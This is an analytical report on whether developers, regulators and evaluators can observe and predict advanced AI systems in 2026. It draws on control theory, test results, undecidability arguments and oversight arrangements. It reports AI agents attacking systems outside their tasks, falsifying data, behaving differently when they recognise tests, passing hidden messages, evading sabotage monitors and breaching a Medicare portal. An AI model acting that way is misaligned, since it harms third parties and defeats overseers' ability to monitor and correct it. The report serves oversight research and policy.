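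Tests of disposition have the added problem that behaviour can depend on small details. UK AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulated environment that seemed to have been given internet access by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. When the instructions ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500. Because the rate depends on the instructions, and a real user might write something different from both versions, neither figure can be taken as Astra's disposition.

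Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo doesn't think Astra's low rates of misbehaviour are much evidence about the model either way, because Apollo had only three days for the tests, and in many of them Astra wrote that it thought it was being tested.

### Evaluation awareness

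Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Astra expressed it in 50.6 per cent of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting. At the next setting down, Astra expressed it in 41.1 per cent, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5.

Researchers at Apollo and OpenAI had already found evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In September 2025 they published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study of models they had trained to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user. In tests, the training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models' chains of thought often mentioned that this might be a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers made the models more aware of being tested,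 and more common when they made them less aware. The researchers therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

How much this distorts a result depends on how often a model recognises tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises half the tests, overseers will measure a rate of 0.5 per cent, half the true rate. If it recognises 99 out of 100, they will measure 0.01 per cent, a hundredth of the true rate. At the rates of test recognition that Apollo measured for Astra, the error would therefore be modest, provided that Astra writes down its suspicion whenever it suspects a test.

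Overseers can try to avoid the problem by making tests more realistic. In OpenAI's simulation of past coding tasks, Astra expressed evaluation awareness in only 9.6 per cent of runs, though this was still more than Sol's 2.8 per cent. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is useful evidence, but it relies on the chain of thought to identify runs in which the models suspected a test. Astra tends to write down less of its reasoning, so the check may miss more cases than it would have with earlier models.

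Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. In UK AISI's tests, Astra often considered that its environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only when it knew they were not real, the results would be weaker evidence that it would attack real ones. But UK AISI points out that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their tasks, so a model's belief that its targets are simulated may not protect real ones.

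### A process that reacts to its sensor

The rank test for observability assumes that H, which describes what the sensors measure, stays the same whatever the process does. This is a poor assumption about a model that can detect a monitor or a test and behave differently as a result, unlike a room, whose temperature does not change when someone reads the thermometer. OpenAI found that merely telling Astra that a monitor was reading its chain of thought could change what it wrote there.

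Engineers have ways to deal with sensors that affect what they measure. A voltmeter draws current from a circuit and so lowers the voltage slightly, but an engineer who knows the meter's resistance can correct for this. Nobody has a comparable correction for evaluation awareness, and a correction that worked for Sol might not work for Astra.

Regulators of companies and people have always faced the same difficulty. That is why water samples outside the manager's control mattered in Walkerton, and why inspectors make unannounced visits. OpenAI similarly plants a vulnerable service in a cyber test to see whether agents will attack it. But Sol's agents sometimes discussed in their chains of thought how the trap was built, and such a test is less useful if agents can recognise it.

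Overseers have a better chance of observing a system's state if they use sensors that fail in different ways. In another experiment, OpenAI told its models to carry out a hidden act of sabotage while doing ordinary coding work. Monitors that could see the models' actions caught far more of the sabotage than monitors that could read only the chain of thought. When a monitor could read everything and OpenAI set it to flag anything suspicious, the models almost never escaped detection.

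That setting tolerates many false alarms, so it shows what is possible more than what is practical. OpenAI's working system has to rank its alerts, and only those with the highest priority page the security team. Astra sometimes completed the sabotage without triggering a highest-priority alert. A lower-priority alert still leaves a record, but somebody has to read it and recognise what it means. On 27 June, the people who investigated an alert let the test continue.

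## Can overseers hold an adequate model of an advanced AI system?

In June 2026, OpenAI's staff knew that agents in a cyber test were leaving each other messages, but they did not foresee that the agents would break into another company's systems. The model condition requires an overseer to predict such actions well enough to choose a safe response.

### What developers know about a trained network

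Leveson expects a process model to include the required relationships, the current state and the possible changes. The engineers of a batch reactor can describe all three in terms of temperatures and flows. The developers of a language model also know a great deal about it, but they know much more about its individual numbers than about its behaviour.

A language model's state changes in two ways. When the model runs, it adds tokens to its text, and the developer's computers calculate from the weights and the text so far how probable each possible next token is. When the model trains, a rule like this one changes every weight:

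new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The slope is how fast the model's error on the training examples rises as the weight increases, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. Developers chose these procedures, so they know exactly how the next token and the next training step are computed.

But neither procedure contains a term for hacking or deception. A developer can only find out whether an agent will leave its sandbox (the closed environment it is meant to work in) after 10,000 tokens by running it, and a different reply from one of the agent's tools might change the result. A chemical engineer can't track the molecules in a reactor either, but doesn't need to, because there are reliable laws about temperature and pressure. Developers have few comparable laws about how an AI system will behave.

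Stating how the variables should relate is even harder. The reactor's constraint linked the water valve to the catalyst valve, and a programmer could check both. A developer can write that a model must not deceive its users, but nobody knows which relationships among the weights would guarantee that it doesn't.

| Content of the process model | What developers know about the numbers | What they know about behaviour |
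|---|---|---|
| How the variables should relate | Almost nothing that links particular weights to a safety constraint | Written rules for conduct, permissions and access |
| Current state | Exact copies of the weights and the text | Estimates from logs, tests and written reasoning |
| How the state can change | Exact procedures for the next token and the next training step | Results from earlier models, trends and expert judgement |

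Leveson saw an early form of this problem in ordinary software. She wrote in 2004 that it is "quite easy" to build software so complex that nobody can work out how it will behave under all conditions, because no physical materials limit its complexity. In her examples, though, people had at least written the instructions.

### Surprises from narrow training

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, has produced some of the best evidence of how little developers can predict. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves or advocating human eradication. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), the researchers discovered this by accident.

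Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment. They have since produced it with bad advice in many fields, with reinforcement learning, and even with examples that look harmless individually, such as statements of aesthetic preference.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured the effect more systematically in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 narrow datasets and tested each model before and after for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. When scoring a model on the 3,202 test items, they left out any from the same field as its training data, so a model trained on insecure code did not count as misaligned for writing malware. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no increase in misbehaviour.

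In one study, models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ widely in which behaviours had changed. Each model was trained only once on each dataset, so chance may explain some of the differences.

Nobody has settled why the effect occurs. Some researchers think that fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned persona already latent in the model. Others attribute the effect to the intent the examples imply, or to properties of the training process. These theories would lead a developer to expect different results. If implied intent is the cause, for instance, giving the same insecure code an innocent purpose ought to prevent the effect. But Domingues and colleagues write that each theory rests on a different combination of code, data, models and training, so researchers can't yet test one against another.

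The effect is partly predictable, however. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' activations on the test questions before any narrow training. From these they could predict how well aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be after the training. Building such a predictor presumably requires scores from models that have already had the training, so it may be less useful for a new kind of dataset.

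They also tried several learning schedules, looking for one that would teach the narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere, but none clearly succeeded. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* examines whether the effect is unexpected given the internal representations a model had before fine-tuning. If it is not, better theories could eventually let developers foresee it.

### Forecasts of capability

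Developers also have to anticipate what their next model will be able to do. Carlucci and colleagues derive a constraint that safeguards must match or exceed a model's actual capabilities "at all times". Safeguards take time to build, so developers have to start work on them before a model has the capabilities that require them.

Suppose safeguards take six months to build, and the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months. By the time the safeguards are ready, models can complete tasks about 2.8 times as long. A developer that assumed a doubling every seven months would have prepared for tasks only 1.8 times as long.

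The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with a record of accurate forecasting, reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. Benchmarks may exaggerate how useful a model is in practice, but when planning safeguards, underestimating progress is more dangerous than overestimating it.

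Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve, show how fast results can change. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best frontier model scored 0.50 per cent when the benchmark came out in March. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the tasks to a model and manages its memory. A developer that based its plans on the March result would have had about six months to revise them, though these scores alone don't prove that anyone's forecast was wrong.

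The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also reports a score of 99.9 per cent from the same day, on a harness with memory features that OpenAI had designed. A forecast about a model's weights is therefore incomplete unless it also covers the software people will build around them.

Forecasts are also becoming harder to check against results. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. METR's tests may not distinguish a model with a true horizon of 20 hours from one with a true horizon of 60, although the two might need very different safeguards.

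Predicting a loss of control is harder than predicting a benchmark score. Carlucci and colleagues considered estimating the probability of a loss of control by dividing the event into steps, as analysts do for cyberattacks. They decided against this because there is no established way to divide it, no past catastrophe from which to estimate a rate, and no sufficiently mature test of a model's disposition.

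### Requisite variety and a more capable system

Some researchers argue that the problem is permanent because an advanced AI system is too complex or too intelligent for its overseers to model. One argument uses Ashby's law of requisite variety, by which a regulator needs enough distinct responses to match the disturbances it must counter. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing companies' AI agents, cites recent work that applies the law to audits. On this view, a single audit can't be enough because agents that choose their own paths can do too many different things after the auditor has left. The proposal also cites practitioners who warn that human review breaks down at the speed and scale at which agents work.

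This is a good argument against one-off audits, but it doesn't show that a more capable system is always beyond control. Ashby wrote that large systems are hard to regulate mainly because of the variety of the disturbances, which tends to grow with size, rather than because of size itself. A regulator with a fixed capacity faces an absolute limit. But it may be able to increase its capacity or accept a wider range of outcomes, or the disturbances may turn out to vary less than expected.

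*The Law of Requisite Variety* gives a version of the law that allows for buffering, which is anything that absorbs disturbances without having to respond to each one:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(E), V(D) and V(R) are the varieties of the outcomes, the disturbances and the regulator's responses, measured as logarithms, and K is the reduction due to buffering. Suppose an agent can cause 1,024 kinds of trouble, which is 10 bits of variety, and its overseer has 8 responses, which is 3 bits. Without buffering, the outcomes have at least 7 bits of variety, so there are at least 128 of them. Now suppose a sandbox makes the 1,024 kinds of trouble fall into 8 groups of 128, where everything in a group has the same effect. K is then 7 bits, and the minimum falls to a single outcome. The sandbox reduces the variety the overseer has to handle without making the agent less capable.

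The formula counts possibilities but leaves out the agent's advantage in choosing among them. An agent trying to get round its overseer would look for a disturbance the overseer cannot counter, and a more capable agent may be better at finding one. In Ashby's game, the regulator also learns what the disturbance is before responding, which a deceptive agent would try to prevent.

### Predicting a smarter agent

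In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) gives a short proof that people can't precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than any of them, even if they know its goals. If a person could predict all of the system's decisions, they could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the system. But the system is by definition smarter than any person, so no one can predict all of its decisions.

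Someone with a computer can predict a system's decisions without being as smart as the system. Even a poor chess player can predict a chess program's next move by running another copy of the program on the same position, provided it doesn't choose at random. Developers of a language model can likewise test its behaviour by running exact copies of it, but a test is only as good as its imitation of the real situation, including everything that other agents and tools might send.

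The proof also concerns all of a system's decisions. A weak chess player can't predict every move a grandmaster will make, but can often predict that the grandmaster will take an undefended queen.

Yampolskiy accepts much of this. He writes that his result doesn't rule out better-than-random statistical predictions, and that people can often predict an outcome without knowing the steps. The developers of AlphaZero, a program that plays Go, did not know which moves it would choose, but they expected it to try to win, and it did. Such predictions are reassuring about safety only if the overseer knows what the system is trying to achieve. If a very capable agent has acquired a goal that nobody intended, the same reasoning suggests that it will probably achieve it.

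He concludes that people can make AI safer but never 100 per cent safe, and most safety engineers would claim no more than that for a refinery.

### The undecidability proof

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, base their argument on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved that the problem is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can solve it for every program and input.

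No procedure can always determine whether a program would harm people. If one could, it could also be used to determine whether any program T stops on a given input, which no procedure can do for every T. To use it this way, write a new program that runs T on that input in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program does harm if and only if T stops, so determining whether it does harm also determines whether T stops.

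The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. Alfonseca and colleagues mention that engineers do this with restricted kinds of program, for example in train scheduling. They argue that a superintelligence could not be restricted in this way, because it would have to be able to run any program on input as complex as the state of the world. If so, the problem remains even for a single superintelligence, since the checker would have to be correct for an endless range of inputs. But they are assuming that a superintelligence must be this general, and a developer might choose to build something more limited.

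The theorem also uses a very strict definition of containment, under which the control has to stop every harmful program and allow every harmless one. An overseer who puts safety first can drop the second requirement and refuse any program that nobody has proved harmless. This overseer will not approve a harmful program, as long as the proofs are correct and cover every kind of harm that matters. So the theorem means that an overseer who wants certainty has to refuse some useful programs, but it doesn't determine how many.

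*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) explains the proof with a model that contains a copy of its own verifier. The model runs the verifier on itself, then gives a misaligned answer if the verdict is "aligned" and behaves well if the verdict is "misaligned". The example is less artificial than it sounds, since coding agents inside AI companies can read the code of their own safeguards. But a verifier that approves only models it can prove are aligned would reject this one. The model would then behave well, so the overseer would only have rejected a harmless program.

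Melo and colleagues also point out that an ordinary neural network always finishes its calculation, so the halting problem doesn't arise. If the input has L bits, one could in principle test all 2ᴸ possible inputs, though they admit that this is intractable. A message of 125 characters takes about 1,000 bits, which allows roughly 10³⁰¹ different inputs. An agent can also write new programs and run them on other computers, so whoever checks the agent has to check those programs too.

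Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem, which covers properties of what a program computes. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), the physicist Matthew Fox objects that containment also depends on how a program works. Two programs might give identical answers, while one of them briefly writes a secret into its memory, where an observer could read it. Rice's theorem would then not apply. Fox's objection also affects the harm checker proof, which assumes that running T can't itself do harm.

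Fox still suspects that containment is undecidable. He cites five informal experiments in which one person played a confined AI and another played its gatekeeper. In three of them, the "AI" persuaded the gatekeeper to release it. These experiments are evidence that people are easy to persuade, but have little to do with decidability.

A more recent version of the argument, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, combines the halting problem with Gödel's incompleteness theorems and concludes that sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. This goes too far if it means that overseers can predict nothing useful. Ordinary computers can also run arbitrary programs, yet people can usually predict well enough what their computers will do. Alfonseca and colleagues concede this about smartphones, which people use every day without proof that an app won't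 start a nuclear war, but they doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. They may be right, but the reason would have to be how a superintelligence behaves, because the theorem applies equally to phones.

### Which differences an overseer can ignore

An overseer's process model only has to be complete enough to enforce the constraint, so it can treat different states as one if they need the same response. Someone who has to decide whether to stop an agent doesn't need to know which of a thousand harmful commands it is about to issue. Yampolskiy cites a similar result by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change by simple rules. For some of these, nobody can predict the details without running the whole process, but a simpler model can predict the large-scale behaviour.

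An overseer can mistakenly group together kinds of misalignment that need different safeguards. In a study of fine-tuned models that Domingues and colleagues cite, models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tended to make directly harmful recommendations. Suppose one model of each kind gives misaligned answers 10 per cent of the time. The first would be more dangerous as an agent with access to a company's computers, and the second as a medical adviser. A developer that knows only this rate can't tell which safeguards either model needs.

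### Narrower and more predictable systems

Overseers can also change the system so that a simpler model of it is good enough. Melo and colleagues propose passing every output of a network through a judge, a program that checks the output against a rule. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a safe substitute. Their example is a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. The raw output might be 1.3, which can't be a probability, so a final step forces every output to lie between 0 and 1. Overseers can know that this constraint will hold without understanding the network.

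The same method works for an agent if the rule is exact, such as a list of permitted commands. It works less well for a rule against deception, because someone first has to write a program that recognises deception. Melo and colleagues consider defining such a judge the main practical difficulty.

The overseer also needs a correct model of the barrier. OpenAI's staff lacked one when agents turned the package service into a message board. A narrower environment has fewer ways around the barrier, but it also limits what the agent can do. Fox repeats the philosopher David Chalmers's point that a machine with no information about the real world can't help with any real problem.

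Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, suggest that overseers may not need to control the AI itself. They define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and argue that people could stay in control of what they care about, such as the food supply, without directly controlling every AI system. A delivery company, for example, influences its drivers through rules and bonuses rather than steering their trucks.

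In the same way, a company that keeps a copy of its database where no agent can reach it doesn't have to predict whether an agent will delete the original. This helps only with damage the company can undo, and a backup can't make stolen data secret again. Chin and colleagues also warn that people can lose control through disruption alone, even if no AI system gains it.

Another approach is to design the AI to be predictable from the start. Melo and colleagues would build systems from a few operations with a proven safety property, combining them only in ways that preserve it. Leveson similarly asked software engineers to impose on their programs the discipline that physical materials impose on machines. The approach is realistic for a property such as always finishing a calculation, but nobody has comparable building blocks for honesty.

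Developers can try instead to make training produce more predictable behaviour. According to Domingues and colleagues, existing methods reduce emergent misalignment without removing it. Some only hide it, so that a system passes the standard tests but misbehaves in certain contexts. A developer that uses such a method may have a worse model of its system than before, because the test results seem to show that the problem has gone.

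### AI monitors

People can't read everything that thousands of agents write, so developers use other AI models to watch them. In *The CASE Framework*, machines deal with the variety while people set the limits and take responsibility for the results. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, often with the help of weaker AI systems.

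A monitor reduces how much of the agents' activity people have to follow, but by Leveson's rule for supervising automation, those people also need a model of the monitor. In an airliner accident at Nagoya, the pilots' understanding of the automation did not match its design. Similarly, staff who receive no alert need to know whether that means nothing happened or that their monitor tends to miss this kind of misbehaviour.

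Leveson also argues that software can be safety-critical even if it only advises people. Software that helps a person decide indirectly controls the process, and its errors can lead to accidents. This applies to a monitor that only ranks alerts, because the ranking influences which cases people read.

The measured results are mixed, as they were in OpenAI's sabotage tests with Astra. Domingues and colleagues cite a study in which the measured rate of misalignment changed substantially when researchers scored the same answers with a different AI judge or threshold. They themselves used two judges from different model families to reduce this kind of bias.

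Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens when the overseer is weaker than the system it oversees. They had models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to deceive or outwit the other, and measured the gap in ability with Elo ratings. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen system were 400 points ahead. In chess, a player with that lead is expected to score about ten points for every one the opponent scores.

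| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7 per cent |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5 per cent |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0 per cent |
| Wargames | 9.4 per cent |

The rates fall further as the gap widens. They are a problem for any plan that requires the overseer to beat a stronger model on equal terms. But a developer can give the overseer an advantage by restricting the stronger model's access, reading its logs and activations, and running the same test many times.

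Using several monitors helps only if they make different mistakes. Two monitors that each miss 10 per cent of violations will both miss only 1 per cent if their errors are independent, but still 10 per cent if they miss the same violations. Monitors trained on similar data may well miss the same ones, so a company that multiplies the two rates without checking could underestimate the number of missed violations tenfold.

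A monitor might also need a monitor of its own. Melo and colleagues describe a similar regress in verification, where proving something about one computer takes a much larger computer, which nobody has verified either. In practice, the chain can end with a part simple enough for people to understand, but such a part can enforce only simple constraints. An example is a program that cuts the power if it detects a connection to the internet.

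### Not met yet, or impossible to meet?

The answer depends on the constraint. The table gives four examples, from narrowest to broadest. The assessments in the third column are inferences from the evidence above.

| Constraint | What the overseer has to predict | Position in 2026 | Do the theorems rule it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent must not reach the internet during training | Which routes it could use | Partly met, since agents have found routes that staff had missed | No |
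| Safeguards must match a model's capabilities | What the next model will be able to do | Not reliably met | No |
| An agent must not attack outside systems, even in situations nobody has tested | How it would behave in those situations | Not met | They rule out a perfect general test, but not good predictions or restrictions on the agent |
| The overseer must stop every harmful program and allow every harmless one | The effects of any program on any input | Not met | Yes |

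Most real safety constraints are more like the first three than the fourth, and for these the impossibility arguments are not a reason to stop looking for an adequate model. But answering those arguments doesn't provide a model, and a developer that lacks one today can't rely on someone finding one later.

Leveson compares new technology with the high-pressure steam engines of the early nineteenth century. Engineers knew how steam moved a piston but understood little about how pressure built up in a boiler or how corrosion weakened it. Because of this, boilers often exploded and attempts to add safety devices failed. Accident rates fell quickly only after the middle of the century, when engineers had worked out how boilers generate steam. This precedent is hopeful for AI because the ignorance was temporary, but people used the engines for decades before it ended. Unlike a boiler, an AI system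 may also behave differently when someone is inspecting it.

Outsiders know little about how good developers' process models are. Carlucci and colleagues found that the public record does not describe the process model behind four of the governance tasks they examined, including assessing catastrophic risk and deciding to pause a system. Developers may have such models without publishing them.

A developer could test its understanding of a model by recording predictions before each training run. Before fine-tuning on a new dataset, for example, its staff could write down which of the eight behaviours in Domingues and colleagues' benchmark they expect to get worse, and by how much. If their predictions are no more accurate than assuming nothing will change, they should not rely on the same understanding to decide which safeguards the model doesn't need.

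## Can regulators and outside evaluators meet the two conditions from further away?

Regulators and outside evaluators learn most of what they know about an AI system from the company that built it, so their main sensor is part of the process they have to control. Ontario's environment ministry had the same problem when it asked the manager of Walkerton's utility whether the utility was correcting its faults.

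### What outsiders can see

The table lists the main feedback channels as of early December 2026.

| Channel | What outsiders see | Who sees it | How often | Can they compel it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System cards | The developer's summary of its tests and safeguards | Everyone | With major models | Only in outline |
| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks, serious incidents, summaries of risk from internal use | The public sees the frameworks; a state office receives the rest | Incidents within 15 days, summaries about every three months | Yes |
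| New York's RAISE Act | Safety frameworks, serious incidents | The public and the state | Incidents within 72 hours, from January 2027 | Yes |
| Illinois's audits | What an auditor finds at the developer | The auditor | Yearly from 2028 | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Documents and the model itself | European Commission | When the Commission asks | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Tests by UK AISI | How a model behaves in tests | UK AISI, which publishes some results | Before some releases | No |
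| Embedded evaluators | Internal models, data and staff, within agreed limits | The evaluators | For weeks or months at a time | No |
| White House accord | Whatever a company shows its outside auditor or evaluator | The auditor or evaluator | By agreement | No |

The European Commission has the most freedom to choose what it looks at. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these are insufficient, or if it is investigating a risk to the EU as a whole, it can evaluate the model and ask for the source code. It can fine a developer that refuses. The American state laws mostly require developers to publish certain documents or send them to the state, which therefore relies on the developer's observations.

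A regulator may find it hard to judge how much work lies behind such a document. Carlucci and colleagues found nobody named in developers' published material as responsible for reporting incidents or for writing the quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk, though someone in each company may well do both jobs. The researchers also point out that neither California's law nor the EU's code of practice defines loss of control fully enough to guide consistent oversight. Two developers could therefore use different definitions, and one might report an event that the other would leave out.

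System cards reach the widest audience, but the developer decides most of the detail in them. OpenAI's card for its o3 and o4-mini models stated that the training data included public information and material from partners, users and human trainers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index of how open developers are, scores OpenAI zero on disclosing how it acquires data.

Governments sometimes see a model before the public does. According to the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), OpenAI showed the US government what its GPT-5.6 models could do before launching them in June. At the government's request, OpenAI first released them only to a small group of partners. A developer that cared less about its relations with the government might have refused.

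Evaluators who test a finished model also depend on the developer's cooperation. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire. It had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

Such tests also come late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a model can do serious harm inside the company developing it long before release, and that much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use. Apollo wants to work as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the Hugging Face attack supports it, because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

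### Demanding information by law

Overseers with the legal power to demand information may not get it quickly. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company under state laws on public nuisance and unfair competition.

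Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026)). His office counts at least 80 incidents and claims that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about them.

No court has tested these allegations. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson responds that the company has dealt constructively with the attorney general and has published detailed technical and independent reports. Those reports may cover one attack thoroughly but include little about dozens of others. If Bonta is right, California still didn't know the full extent of the problem weeks after it used its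 subpoena power.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Both companies later signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement in which developers promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The first detailed arrangements differ considerably.

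Anthropic gave a team from METR access in October, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI announced its four evaluators a month later. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest team whose size is public. The table also draws on Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

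| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Systems and data | Tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Material on four agreed questions, for agreed models and periods |
| Conversations with staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information, details of model architecture | Information that is technically hard to provide, a security risk or intellectual property |
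| Publication | No veto, but redactions in narrow categories set in advance | Apollo's own conclusions, but OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |

Apollo will investigate whether training encourages models to undermine their developer's controls, whether tests can provoke them into doing so, whether they have done so inside the company, and whether the reasoning behind such behavior would be detectable. These questions cover much of what overseers need to know about a model's disposition. But an evaluator allowed to look only at agreed models and periods could miss a problem that begins elsewhere. The Hugging Face attack, for example, began in a research test.

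Conversations with staff matter because employees know about problems that nobody has written down. Apollo can publish what it learns from these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers can at least tell whether a finding was blocked or there was nothing to report.

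The other three evaluators have narrower tasks. According to the terms that thezvi quotes, METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed, and it can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

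Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, thinks these terms fall well short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

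Employees must also feel free to talk. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)). OpenAI disputes this. Even if the company is right, employees who believe otherwise may tell an evaluator less.

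Trade secrets are harder to deal with because some are also evidence about safety. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the negotiations said that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports. METR's terms at Anthropic are less restrictive, but they exclude details of model architecture, which can affect how easily overseers can monitor a model.

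It is also difficult to keep evaluators independent. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consultancy that already runs a joint business group with it, and Anthropic pays for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators wrote in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR and most other evaluators are nonprofits, which avoids this conflict, but it is unclear who will pay for a much larger programme.

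### The Medicare portal

A breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 shows where delays can build up when the developer is the sensor. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health institute. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

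The dates below are in Australian time. Many reports put the breach on 18 June, which was still the date in the United States. Counting from 18 June to the Australian date of OpenAI's email gives 84 days, but the gap is 83 days when both dates are in the same time zone.

| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | By 12 August | At most 54 |
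| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | At least 29 |
| The agency's security staff see the email | 11 September | 1.5 |
| They confirm the flaw in the portal | 15 September | 4 |
| The prime minister's office and national cyber and AI bodies learn of it | About 19 September | 4 |

Most of the delay came before OpenAI found the breach in its own records, during a review of billions of agent runs. The company then waited about four weeks before telling anyone in the Australian government. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said it had wanted to understand more of the facts first. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he called the response "not good enough" and said OpenAI had learnt to inform people even when its information was incomplete.

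Australia is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome. A deadline that starts when the company learns of a breach would shorten only the second delay. If OpenAI had known on 12 August and reported within 72 hours, the government would still have heard 57 days after the breach. Removing the first delay requires better monitoring by the developer, or by the organisations that its agents might attack.

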